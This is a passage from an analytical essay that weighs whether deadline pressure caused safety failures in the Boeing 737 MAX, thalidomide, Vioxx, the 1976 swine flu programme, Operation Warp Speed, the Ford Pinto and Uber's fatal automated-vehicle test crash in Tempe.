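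The FAA already knew about this problem, in which a tester reports to a manager with a delivery date. In a December 2015 settlement, it required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit to stop advocating for the company. The settlement covered 13 investigations. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms, having made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the preceding years. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020.

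### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They struggled to hold the nose up until a third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded only the warnings that had appeared, not that cutting the power had saved the flight. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times without knowing what had worked the day before.

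Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice within ten days of the crash, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding.

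A rough calculation shows how that decision could have looked reasonable. Suppose that 3,600 aircraft, about the number on order in 2017, each fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would then mean one for every 7,200 aircraft-years of service. About 250 MAXs were in service at the time of the first crash. In the 19 weeks before the second, they would have flown about 90 aircraft-years, which gives roughly a one in 80 chance of another crash. The second crash most naturally suggested that the estimate had been far too low, and the first, within 17 months of the aircraft entering service, should already have raised that suspicion. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

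### Haste, or a bad design?

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. In the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the chairman, Peter DeFazio, accused Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety. The staff also knew which system had failed, so they could pick from 600,000 pages the few emails that now look prophetic. The engineers who received those emails were probably dealing with many other concerns that came to nothing. The staff did not examine how delegation worked at any other manufacturer. Even if the staff were partisan, the emails and minutes are genuine records of what Boeing's employees wrote in 2013.

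The case for haste also varies from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Evidence that cost, schedule or sales shaped it | Connection to the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Put new engines on the 737 | Strong: Boeing reversed its plans within months of losing part of American's business | Indirect: the new engines created the need for MCAS |
| Reject synthetic airspeed | Strong: managers objected to the cost and to the risk of simulator training | Unclear: it might have exposed a false reading, but would not by itself have stopped MCAS |
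| Present MCAS as part of an older system | Strong: the minutes give the reason | Plausible: the FAA might have looked harder, and pilots might have known about it |
| Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Weak: no main finding gives a commercial reason | Direct |
| Skip a new failure analysis in 2016 | Weak: the timing was late, but no main finding gives a reason | Probably close |

The evidence of pressure is weakest for the decisions that led most directly to the crashes. Engineers may have chosen one sensor simply because they assumed a pilot would correct any fault within four seconds, which would make a false reading a nuisance and a second sensor of little use. An unhurried team could have made the same design error. But Boeing had evidence against the assumption from 2012, and acting on it would probably have meant more training or a redesign, both of which the programme was trying to avoid.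 Commercial pressure may not have caused the error, but it is a plausible reason why Boeing left it uncorrected for six years.

Other investigators put less emphasis on haste. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, focused on the certification process. The House Transportation Committee quotes its warning that a review limited to the changed parts of an aircraft can miss how those changes affect the rest of the aircraft and its crew. An internal FAA review drafted in February 2019 found no breach of the rules, but noted that both Boeing and the FAA had relied on certain assumptions. The committee concluded from this that the rules were inadequate, which would mean that even an honest company under no time pressure could have legally built the same aircraft.

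The accident reports point to maintenance and crew as well as design. Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting the Lion Air sensor repair showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the licence of the Florida firm that had rebuilt the sensor. The Ethiopian first officer had flown only 207 hours on 737s, and both the NTSB and its French counterpart complained that the final Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's performance. The Lion Air captain, however, had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not build aircraft with traps for pilots to overcome.

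In both crashes, the same software turned a sensor fault into a dive, although the airlines had different mechanics and pilots and the faults themselves differed. Better maintenance or a quicker crew might have prevented either crash, but the shared pattern is strong evidence that the design was dangerous, though it does not show whether Boeing had hurried.

In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid and that the system did not affect flight safety. A year later it apologised for the content of its employees' messages and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. It also changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee calls these changes a tacit confession. They show that a safer design was feasible, but a company would probably make them after two crashes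 whether its original mistake came from haste or ignorance.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the aircraft, a nearly new 737 MAX 9. The panel was a door plug, which fills a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left the Renton factory, which Pierson had warned about. Workers there had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody had made the required record of its removal, so nothing prompted anyone to check the bolts.

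In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, and it also criticised the FAA's oversight. These findings are consistent with Boeing putting output first, but the official cause is poor control of the work, which could occur at any production speed. The FAA did target speed in its response, limiting Boeing to 38 MAXs a month in January 2024 and raising the limit to 42 only in October 2025. Unlike a fine, a production limit removes the reward for rushing, because the company cannot sell aircraft it is not allowed to build.

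The criminal cases concerned whether the FAA was deceived, not whether Boeing rushed the plane. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. A Texas jury acquitted Forkner, the only person charged, in March 2022. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors replaced it with a settlement worth about $1.1 billion that required no guilty plea, and in November 2025 the same judge reluctantly dismissed the case. The case against Boeing therefore never went to trial, where a court could have examined why its managers made the choices they did.

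## Case histories from medicines and vaccines

Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, whereas a drug company that wants faster approval has to press reviewers at the FDA. In the history of medicines, harm has not always been linked to speed. The painkiller Vioxx may have injured tens of thousands of Americans, though there is little sign that anyone rushed it. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine and have rarely caused serious harm.

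### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it over the counter as a sedative that supposedly had no side effects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Fourteen companies sold it in 46 countries, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

A possible warning came before thalidomide's launch. A Grünenthal employee gave samples to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. One such birth proves little, because birth defects can have other causes. But the company went on to sell the drug to pregnant women without good evidence that it was safe for them.

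In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. According to the WIS Archive, the company had reason to think approval was a formality. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had just joined the agency. She found gaps in the application and asked for more safety tests. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the company declined and applied five more times. Kelsey turned it down each time, despite pressure from the company.

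She treated missing evidence as a reason to wait. She had not foreseen the birth defects, and when she began her review she knew nothing of what was happening in Europe. She could wait because she had stop authority, the power to halt work on safety grounds without the consent of the people responsible for the schedule.

WETA counts more than 2,500 damaged babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. The United States had over three times West Germany's population, so it might have had 8,000 cases if the drug had sold as well there. The case is strong evidence that Kelsey's delay prevented harm and good evidence that a company pressed a regulator. It is weaker evidence that haste made the drug dangerous, because a company can test a drug poorly without a deadline.

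The delay also did patients little harm because they had other sedatives, whereas delaying a life-saving medicine would do more. President Kennedy gave Kelsey the government's highest civilian service award.

On 10 October 1962 Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. The requirement to prove effectiveness was new, although thalidomide had worked as a sedative and its problem was safety. The law also ended approval by default, and the 1992 review deadlines did not restore it.

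### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Over the next five years more than 80 million patients took it and its annual sales passed $2.5 billion, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The article argues that Merck and the FDA could have prevented the disaster by heeding earlier warnings.

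The main warning came in 2000 from the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Those on Vioxx had more heart problems. NEJM Clinician reports that Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart.

The trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, because nobody in it took a placebo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in every 1,000 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, against one in 1,000 on naproxen. If the rate without either drug would have been one in 1,000, Vioxx quadrupled the risk. If it would have been four in 1,000, Vioxx had no effect on the risk and naproxen cut it by three quarters.

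Merck could have tested Vioxx in people with heart disease to find out which explanation was right, but it kept promoting the drug instead. *Vioxx, FDA, and NEJM* (Berman, 2021) describes a television interview in which the former skater Dorothy Hamill praised Vioxx. Merck had scripted and rehearsed her remarks, which left out the risk of fatal heart attacks.

The answer came when Merck tested whether Vioxx could stop growths in the bowel from returning, this time against a placebo. Patients who had taken Vioxx for more than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than those on the placebo, and Merck took the drug off the market.

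The number of people Vioxx harmed is still disputed. In November 2004, David Graham, an FDA safety researcher, told the Senate that the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on large doses of Vioxx as on Celebrex, its main rival, and 1.5 times as high on smaller doses (Graham, 2004). This implied nearly 28,000 extra cases. He considered that figure far too low and preferred estimates based on the risks in Merck's own trials, which gave 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and strokes, according to *FDA is incapable of protecting US "against another Vioxx"* (Lenzer, 2004). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* reports that he also spoke of as many as 55,000 premature deaths.

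The highest figure is five times the lowest, largely because each depends on what Vioxx is compared with. If naproxen does protect the heart, an estimate based on VIGOR wrongly includes some heart attacks that patients would have had without any drug. In 2005 the FDA concluded that large, long-term trials did not clearly show drugs of this type to be riskier for the heart than older painkillers. If they are not riskier, many patients would have run a similar risk on whatever they took instead, and the harm from choosing Vioxx was smaller than Graham thought.

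The main complaint against Merck is about what it did after VIGOR, not how quickly it developed the drug. Before a launch, a company gains by finishing its tests early, but once the drug is on sale, it gains by delaying any test that might end the sales. Merck's sales of the drug were $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 million for each day without an answer on heart risk. A deadline would have helped patients. If the FDA had been able to require a placebo trial in 2000, with a fixed date for the results, doctors might have had an answer a year or two earlier.

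The boards in Armstrong's Panalba experiment faced the same temptation to defend a drug already on sale, and most of them did. Merck's record is more mixed. It explained away one trial but withdrew its drug after the next without an order from the FDA, and its chief executive defended the withdrawal at the Senate hearing, according to CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004). The second trial was much harder to explain away, so the withdrawal may have been due more to the evidence than to a change in Merck's attitude.

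### The 1976 swine flu programme

Early in 1976 two army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with an influenza virus similar to the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). President Gerald Ford's government decided to vaccinate almost the whole population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the disease never reappeared, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report to the next health secretary, Joseph Califano.

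Ford was running for election that year, and critics have blamed some of the programme's failings on the campaign. But a president not facing an election might have made the same choice, given what scientists believed about the 1918 flu pandemic. Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time, had a personal interest in defending his decisions when he wrote about the programme 30 years later.

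The vaccine makers were less eager than the politicians. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology, a CDC official warned in a memo on 5 January, before anyone had identified the Fort Dix virus, that lawsuits might drive the makers out of the business. Ford offered to protect them from liability, and Congress hurried through a law to do it. There is little sign that the makers cut tests as a result, although race models predict that developers take less care without liability. The protection mattered more because it removed the makers' main reason to refuse.

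Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. Vaccination raised the risk about elevenfold, to roughly one in 105,000, according to *1976 swine flu outbreak* (2010), a blog's copy of a Wikipedia article that credits the figures to Neustadt and Fineberg. This is a poor source, but the numbers are plausible. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports just over 450 cases, or about one per 90,000 people if 40 million were vaccinated.

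A slower trial would almost certainly have missed this side effect. At a rate of one in 105,000, researchers would have had to vaccinate about 315,000 volunteers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single case, and one case would not have shown that the vaccine caused it. Haste caused harm instead through the decision to start vaccinating everyone before the virus had spread beyond one army base.

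That decision was defensible in the spring. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who were eventually vaccinated, or 40,000 people. Even if we count each of the 450 cases of Guillain-Barré as a death, vaccinating all 40 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 per cent. But by the time vaccination began in October, nobody had reported a case of the flu outside Fort Dix, Christopher Klein writes on History.com. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for the first new case. Some people would then have been vaccinated too late if a pandemic had come, but since none did, waiting would probably have spared those 450 people the illness.

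Stopping the programme also had a drawback, because it had been supplying people at high risk with a vaccine against A/Victoria, another strain of influenza. In his introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Califano recalls that less than two weeks after taking office he had to decide whether to release stocks of influenza vaccine withheld because of the link with Guillain-Barré.

### Operation Warp Speed

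In May 2020 the American government set up Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines to the public by January 2021. Vaccinations began on 14 December. By the end of that year the government had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

Vaccine developers normally test first on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers (phase 1), then on a larger group (phase 2), and finally on thousands of people, some of whom receive a placebo (phase 3). They usually wait for approval before starting large-scale production. Warp Speed overlapped many of these steps. General Gustave Perna, its chief operating officer, told the Senate that this saved time without leaving out any critical step (Perna (2021), in *Statement by General Gustave F. Perna*). GAO broadly agreed that the companies had followed traditional practice, but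 its more detailed account shows that not all of the time saved came from spending money.

| What changed | Who stood to lose if it went wrong |
|---|---|
| Factories made doses during the trials | The government, which would have paid for useless vaccine |
| Companies prepared phase 3 sites while still applying to start phase 1 | The government, which would have paid for unused sites |
| Every company that reached phase 3 began it before phase 1 had ended | Phase 3 volunteers |
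| One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of six months | Phase 3 volunteers |
| At least half of the six companies began phase 1 before finishing certain animal studies | Phase 1 volunteers |
| The FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up, against the six months or more it wants for a full licence | The public |

The changes in the first two rows could not make a vaccine more dangerous, because the government would have thrown away the doses if a trial had failed. The other changes meant that the companies or the FDA knew less when they made their decisions, though often not much less. Several companies already had safety data from vaccines built on the same technology, and one had more than ten earlier animal studies. All six tested their vaccines on small groups first. Each phase 3 trial still included 30,000 to 50,000 people, and the first two vaccines to finish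 phase 3 were about 95 per cent effective. However, GAO relied heavily on what the companies told it and did not assess whether the vaccines met the legal standard for approval.

The brake firm in the earlier example could save time in the same two ways. It could rent two more cold chambers and finish nine days of tests in three, or it could start building controllers at once and scrap them if the tests went badly. Either would cost money, but the engineer would still see every result before the brake went on a train. If she shipped on Friday without the tests, the firm would avoid that expense by putting passengers at risk.

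Early production can still create pressure, because a manager with a warehouse full of vaccine has a reason to hope that the trial succeeds. Warp Speed limited this pressure by paying for much of the stock, so the companies had less to lose, and by backing six vaccines, so the government did not need any particular one to work.

Money also cannot shorten every test. A company can pay for more volunteers or laboratories, but a pregnancy still takes nine months, and the clearest evidence against Vioxx came from patients who had taken it for more than 18 months.

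### Two months of follow-up

In September 2020 the FDA drafted a rule that at least half of the people vaccinated in a trial must have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), who reviewed vaccines at the agency, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks. Two months would leave time to notice and examine them, and to see whether protection was already fading. They acknowledged arguments for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used new technology.

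The rule made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. White House officials objected to the two-month requirement, according to the House's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, and on 23 September President Trump called the rule "a political move" and said he might not approve it. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, refused to change it, partly because he thought the press would find out about the change and the public would trust the vaccines less. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement without White House permission, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. The White House approved the formal version later that day.

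Accounts of the delay differ. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), a senior official had confirmed the day before that the White House was blocking the rule because it saw "no clinical or medical reason" for it. GBH (2020) reported that two other officials said the rule had only been going through normal review. Democrats ran the subcommittee, and its report uses partisan language, but much of the report's evidence comes from Hahn, a Trump appointee, and from messages that officials wrote at the time.

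It probably helped that the companies, unlike the White House, were not pressing the FDA to move faster. The FDA had told them over the summer what data it would want, and in September nine companies publicly promised not to apply until a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Fierce Pharma (2020) reported that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, said he knew of nobody in the industry who had objected to the rule. Hahn could point to companies that had accepted the wait, an advantage Kelsey did not have when she resisted a company that wanted a quick approval.

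The pressure returned in December. Pfizer had applied for authorisation of its vaccine on 20 November. On the evening of 10 December, Hahn told Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, that the FDA had decided to authorise it. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines "NOW". Meadows then telephoned Hahn and, according to press reports, threatened his job. The FDA issued the authorisation that day. The agency had already made its decision, so the pressure could only speed up the paperwork.

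The virus had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021, so the rule's two-month wait may have led to more deaths. The number of added deaths depends on how much sooner a company could have shown that its vaccine worked. Pfizer, the only company with a chance of applying before the election, did not expect its first results until late October.

### The safety record since 2020

By January 2021 the CDC had recorded 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million doses of Moderna's, according to GAO. Inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining emerged later as the more serious problem. For the 2023–24 version of the two vaccines, the FDA (2025) estimated about 8 cases per million doses in people under 65 and 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24. These rates may not apply to the first doses of 2021. In a study of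 about 300 people who developed heart inflammation after the original vaccines, scans often still showed signs of injury about five months later, and nobody yet knows what these signs mean for long-term health.

Six months of follow-up would probably not have revealed this risk any sooner. The FDA counted cases that appeared within a week of the injection, so the trials were long enough to catch them but too small. At 27 per million, a trial that gave 15,000 people two doses each would have fewer than one case on average, even if every volunteer were a young man.

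Deaths are harder to attribute to the vaccines. In late 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine official, claimed that they had killed at least ten children. The agency's review of 96 reported deaths classed none as certainly caused by a vaccine, two as probably and seven as possibly, according to BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination*. American children had received more than 137 million doses, according to figures in Perfil's *Revelan que se ocultó un informe sobre efectos adversos graves*. If the vaccines caused all nine deaths, they caused about one death per 15 million doses. The true number could be higher, because doctors and families do not report every death, or lower, because a virus could have caused some of the nine.

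Stieber (2026) reported in *FDA: 3 young women may have died from COVID-19 vaccines* that a second FDA review covered 88 deaths among young adults and judged three, all of women aged 19 to 21, to be possibly related to COVID-19 vaccination. The FDA completed that review in February 2026, but the public saw it only when a senator released it in November.

Officials have also held back reassuring findings. In 2026 the FDA stopped its scientists from publishing studies of COVID-19 and shingles vaccines. The studies used millions of patient records and found rare side effects but no major new danger. A health department spokesman cited a "lack of supporting data", according to the Daily Tribune's *US FDA halts publication of vaccine safety studies* (2026). Without the studies, outside researchers cannot easily judge whether the data were too weak or officials just disliked the results.

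## Case histories from cars: the Ford Pinto and Uber's automated vehicle

Business-ethics courses often use the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the United States from 1970 to 1980, as an example of a company that rushed a product and sacrificed its customers' lives. Much of what people remember about the car comes from one magazine investigation. Scholars who later checked the story found that its most famous document could not have influenced the car's original design.

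### The rushed car and the memo

In *Pinto Madness*, a *Mother Jones* article, Dowie (1977) reported that Ford, competing with Volkswagen for small-car buyers, rushed the Pinto into production in about 25 months instead of the usual 43. In crash tests before production, Ford's engineers found that rear-end collisions easily ruptured the fuel system. Ford had already prepared its factory tools by then, so senior managers went ahead with the design.

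A short schedule can plausibly do harm by making faults found late expensive to fix. Making the Pinto's tools took about 18 months, so Ford had to start on them before it had finished testing, and fixing a fault found late meant changing those tools. Unlike the vaccine makers in Operation Warp Speed, Ford would have had to pay most of that cost itself.

Dowie also publicised a Ford memo that valued a human life at $200,000 and found that preventing fuel fires, at $11 a vehicle, would cost more than it was worth. He estimated that Pinto fires had killed 500 to 900 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury.

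In 1978 a California jury awarded $127.8 million to Richard Grimshaw, who was severely burned in a Pinto at age 13, and to the family of the driver, who died. The judge cut the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the result in 1981. A reference entry by Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) still presents the case as one of "callous disregard for public safety".

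Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto in 1978. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, pretrial publicity included the accusation that Ford had been too hasty in trying to sell a car weighing under 2,000 pounds for under $2,000. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

### What the memo was for

Law professor Gary Schwartz re-examined the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale. The company sent it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from the whole American industry, about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built.

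The value of $200,000 per life came from NHTSA. Ford estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, and valued these benefits at $49.5 million, against a cost of $137 million. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the cost if a life was valued at more than about $690,000. A reader may reasonably value a life at more than that, but this is a dispute about a public regulation and a value the regulator had chosen. The judge in the Grimshaw case did not let the plaintiffs use the memo to argue for punitive damages.

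### How many people died

NHTSA knew of 27 deaths up to 1977 in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end collisions. Dowie's estimate was 19 to 33 times as high. The agency's records were incomplete, so it may have missed some deaths, but a better fuel tank might not have saved all 27 people.

Schwartz also compared the Pinto's overall record with those of other small cars, in deaths per million cars:

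| Model | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC Gremlin | 274 | 315 |
| Chevrolet Vega | 288 | 310 |
| Datsun 510 | 294 | 340 |
| Ford Pinto | 298 | 322 |
| Toyota Corolla | 333 | 293 |
| Volkswagen Beetle | 378 | 370 |
| Datsun 1200/210 | 392 | 418 |

The Pinto looks ordinary in this comparison, but total deaths are a poor measure of how safe its fuel tank was. Twenty-seven deaths over those years would be only about 1 per cent of all deaths in Pintos, so even a tank twice as dangerous as the average would hardly change the total. Deaths in fires are a better measure. Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of cars in 1975 and 1976 and had 1.9 per cent of the fatal accidents involving fire. Schwartz accepted that the Pinto was somewhat worse than the average small car for fatal fires after rear-end collisions, the kind at issue in the lawsuits.

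Ford's Pinto prototypes leaked fuel in crash tests at about 20 miles per hour, and cheap improvements were available. In 1978, under pressure from NHTSA, Ford recalled 1.5 million cars to protect their fuel tanks. A Ford manager who asked not to be named therefore went too far in correcting the legend by telling a WardsAuto columnist that exploding Pintos were a myth and citing Schwartz as proof.

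The California appeal court's opinion is better evidence of haste than the memo. It called the Pinto a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering and determined where the tank went, leaving only nine or ten inches of space behind the axle to absorb a crash. But the court was reading the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that had won at trial, and Schwartz pointed out that most American cars of the time had the tank behind the axle. Haste may have kept Ford from choosing a better position, but companies with more time had put the tank in the same place.

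Lee and Ermann (1999) went further in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, arguing from original documents and interviews that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They saw the Pinto as a routine outcome of separate parts of the company doing their usual work within industry and legal standards. This resembles Rasmussen's account of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, in which no department saw the whole risk. Lee and Ermann's account makes a cynical choice by Ford's leaders less likely, but it does not rule out the schedule as a cause, because a tight schedule affects every department.

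### Hindsight, selection and motive

People who know the outcome tend to see warnings that were much less obvious at the time. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated recalls at Ford in the early 1970s, saw early reports of Pinto fires, voted against a recall and drove a Pinto himself. Anyone who reads Ford's test reports now knows which ones to look for, as did the House staff who searched Boeing's emails. Researchers could test for hindsight by giving engineers the crash-test files of several cars from 1970, with the names removed, and asking which cars they would hold back. If the engineers did not single out the Pinto, its tests were a weaker warning than they now seem.

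Case histories also usually begin with a disaster. Suppose companies design 100 cars, 80 of them in a hurry, and one in ten of both the rushed and the unhurried cars has a dangerous fuel tank. A writer who investigates the ten dangerous cars will find that eight were rushed and may blame haste, although it made no difference. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing cars by their schedule instead of their outcome, then comparing the share of rushed and unhurried cars that turned out badly. The studies of drug deadlines and protein structures did something close to this, but nobody seems to have done it for cars of the Pinto's generation.

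People who cite the memo as Ford's motive for the original design are reading that motive into it, because Ford's staff wrote it too late to affect the design. The memo is also weak evidence of the company's attitude, since a firm lobbying a regulator will use whatever arguments the regulator accepts. A document would be better evidence if the people responsible wrote it before the decision, for their own use, and gave their reason in it. Boeing's June 2013 minutes on how to describe MCAS meet that standard. The lack of such a document doesn't prove innocence, though, because managers don't always write down their reasons.

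### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source on the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car recorded its speed, sensor readings and planned movements, so investigators did not have to rely on anyone's memory of the final seconds.

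The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was not at a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians anywhere else. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

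Uber had programmed the car to hold back its brakes for one second in such an emergency, while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

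The software's confusion in the seconds before the delay mattered more than the delay itself, though the delay attracted attention. From the recorded speeds, we estimate that the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39 if there had been no delay and the software had been allowed to brake to reduce the force of a crash. With the quicker braking that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23. The software would almost certainly have had to recognise the danger sooner to avoid hitting her at all.

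Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre tested the standard car with a dummy and also found that the car could avoid the collision or slow down substantially.

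The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to avoid hitting her.

### Pressure or weak practice at Uber

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator, who logged events on a simpler tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles. Working alone, its 254 operators in Tempe could cover twice as many hours of driving as in pairs. The change is the clearest sign of production pressure in the official record, because the company gained output by removing a safeguard.

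Confidence may have mattered as much as pressure. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the second person because testing was going well and the logging had become easier. The operator had completed the same route 73 times. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, so a run of safe trips made a second person more useful at the time Uber decided to do without one.

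Other failings saved Uber little or no time. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. The head of operations was also the safety manager, although he had no experience of safety management. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, even though the company had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Regular checks would not have delayed the programme. Uber seems not to have known how to run a dangerous test, and a later deadline would not necessarily have corrected these failings.

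The braking settings are harder to interpret. Uber gave technical reasons for them, and false alarms are dangerous because a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. But Uber and Volvo solved the radar problem within nine months of the crash. Uber could probably have solved it before testing on public roads, which would have meant starting later, but that doesn't prove that a deadline was the reason it didn't wait.

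The NTSB did not attribute any of these choices to a deadline or a demonstration for management in its findings. *The New York Times* reported such pressure a few days after the crash, citing company documents and two people familiar with the programme. Uber wanted to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, and managers in Arizona hoped to give its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth ride in April. Some employees had told managers they were worried about operators working alone. This is good evidence that the team was under pressure, but weaker evidence that pressure led to the cut to one operator, which came about six months before the planned ride. It does not establish why Uber chose its braking settings.

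Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, and federal safety reports for automated vehicles were voluntary. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

### What Uber changed and who was prosecuted

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. The new software kept track of an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks and braked immediately in an emergency. Uber also left Volvo's own emergency braking on during the tests.

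Uber also created a safety department, with teams independent of those developing and testing the cars. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, but this is weaker than the authority to stop it if a manager can refuse. According to Fortune (2019), Uber said the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber based that claim on its own simulation of a crash it already knew in detail. A better test would use pedestrians whose movements the engineers had not seen. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival.

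In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020, but nobody who had decided that she should work alone faced charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had also named her inattention as the probable cause, but it attributed Uber's failure to supervise her to the company's inadequate safety culture.

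## Government programmes under deadline: the atomic bomb, Chernobyl and the space shuttle

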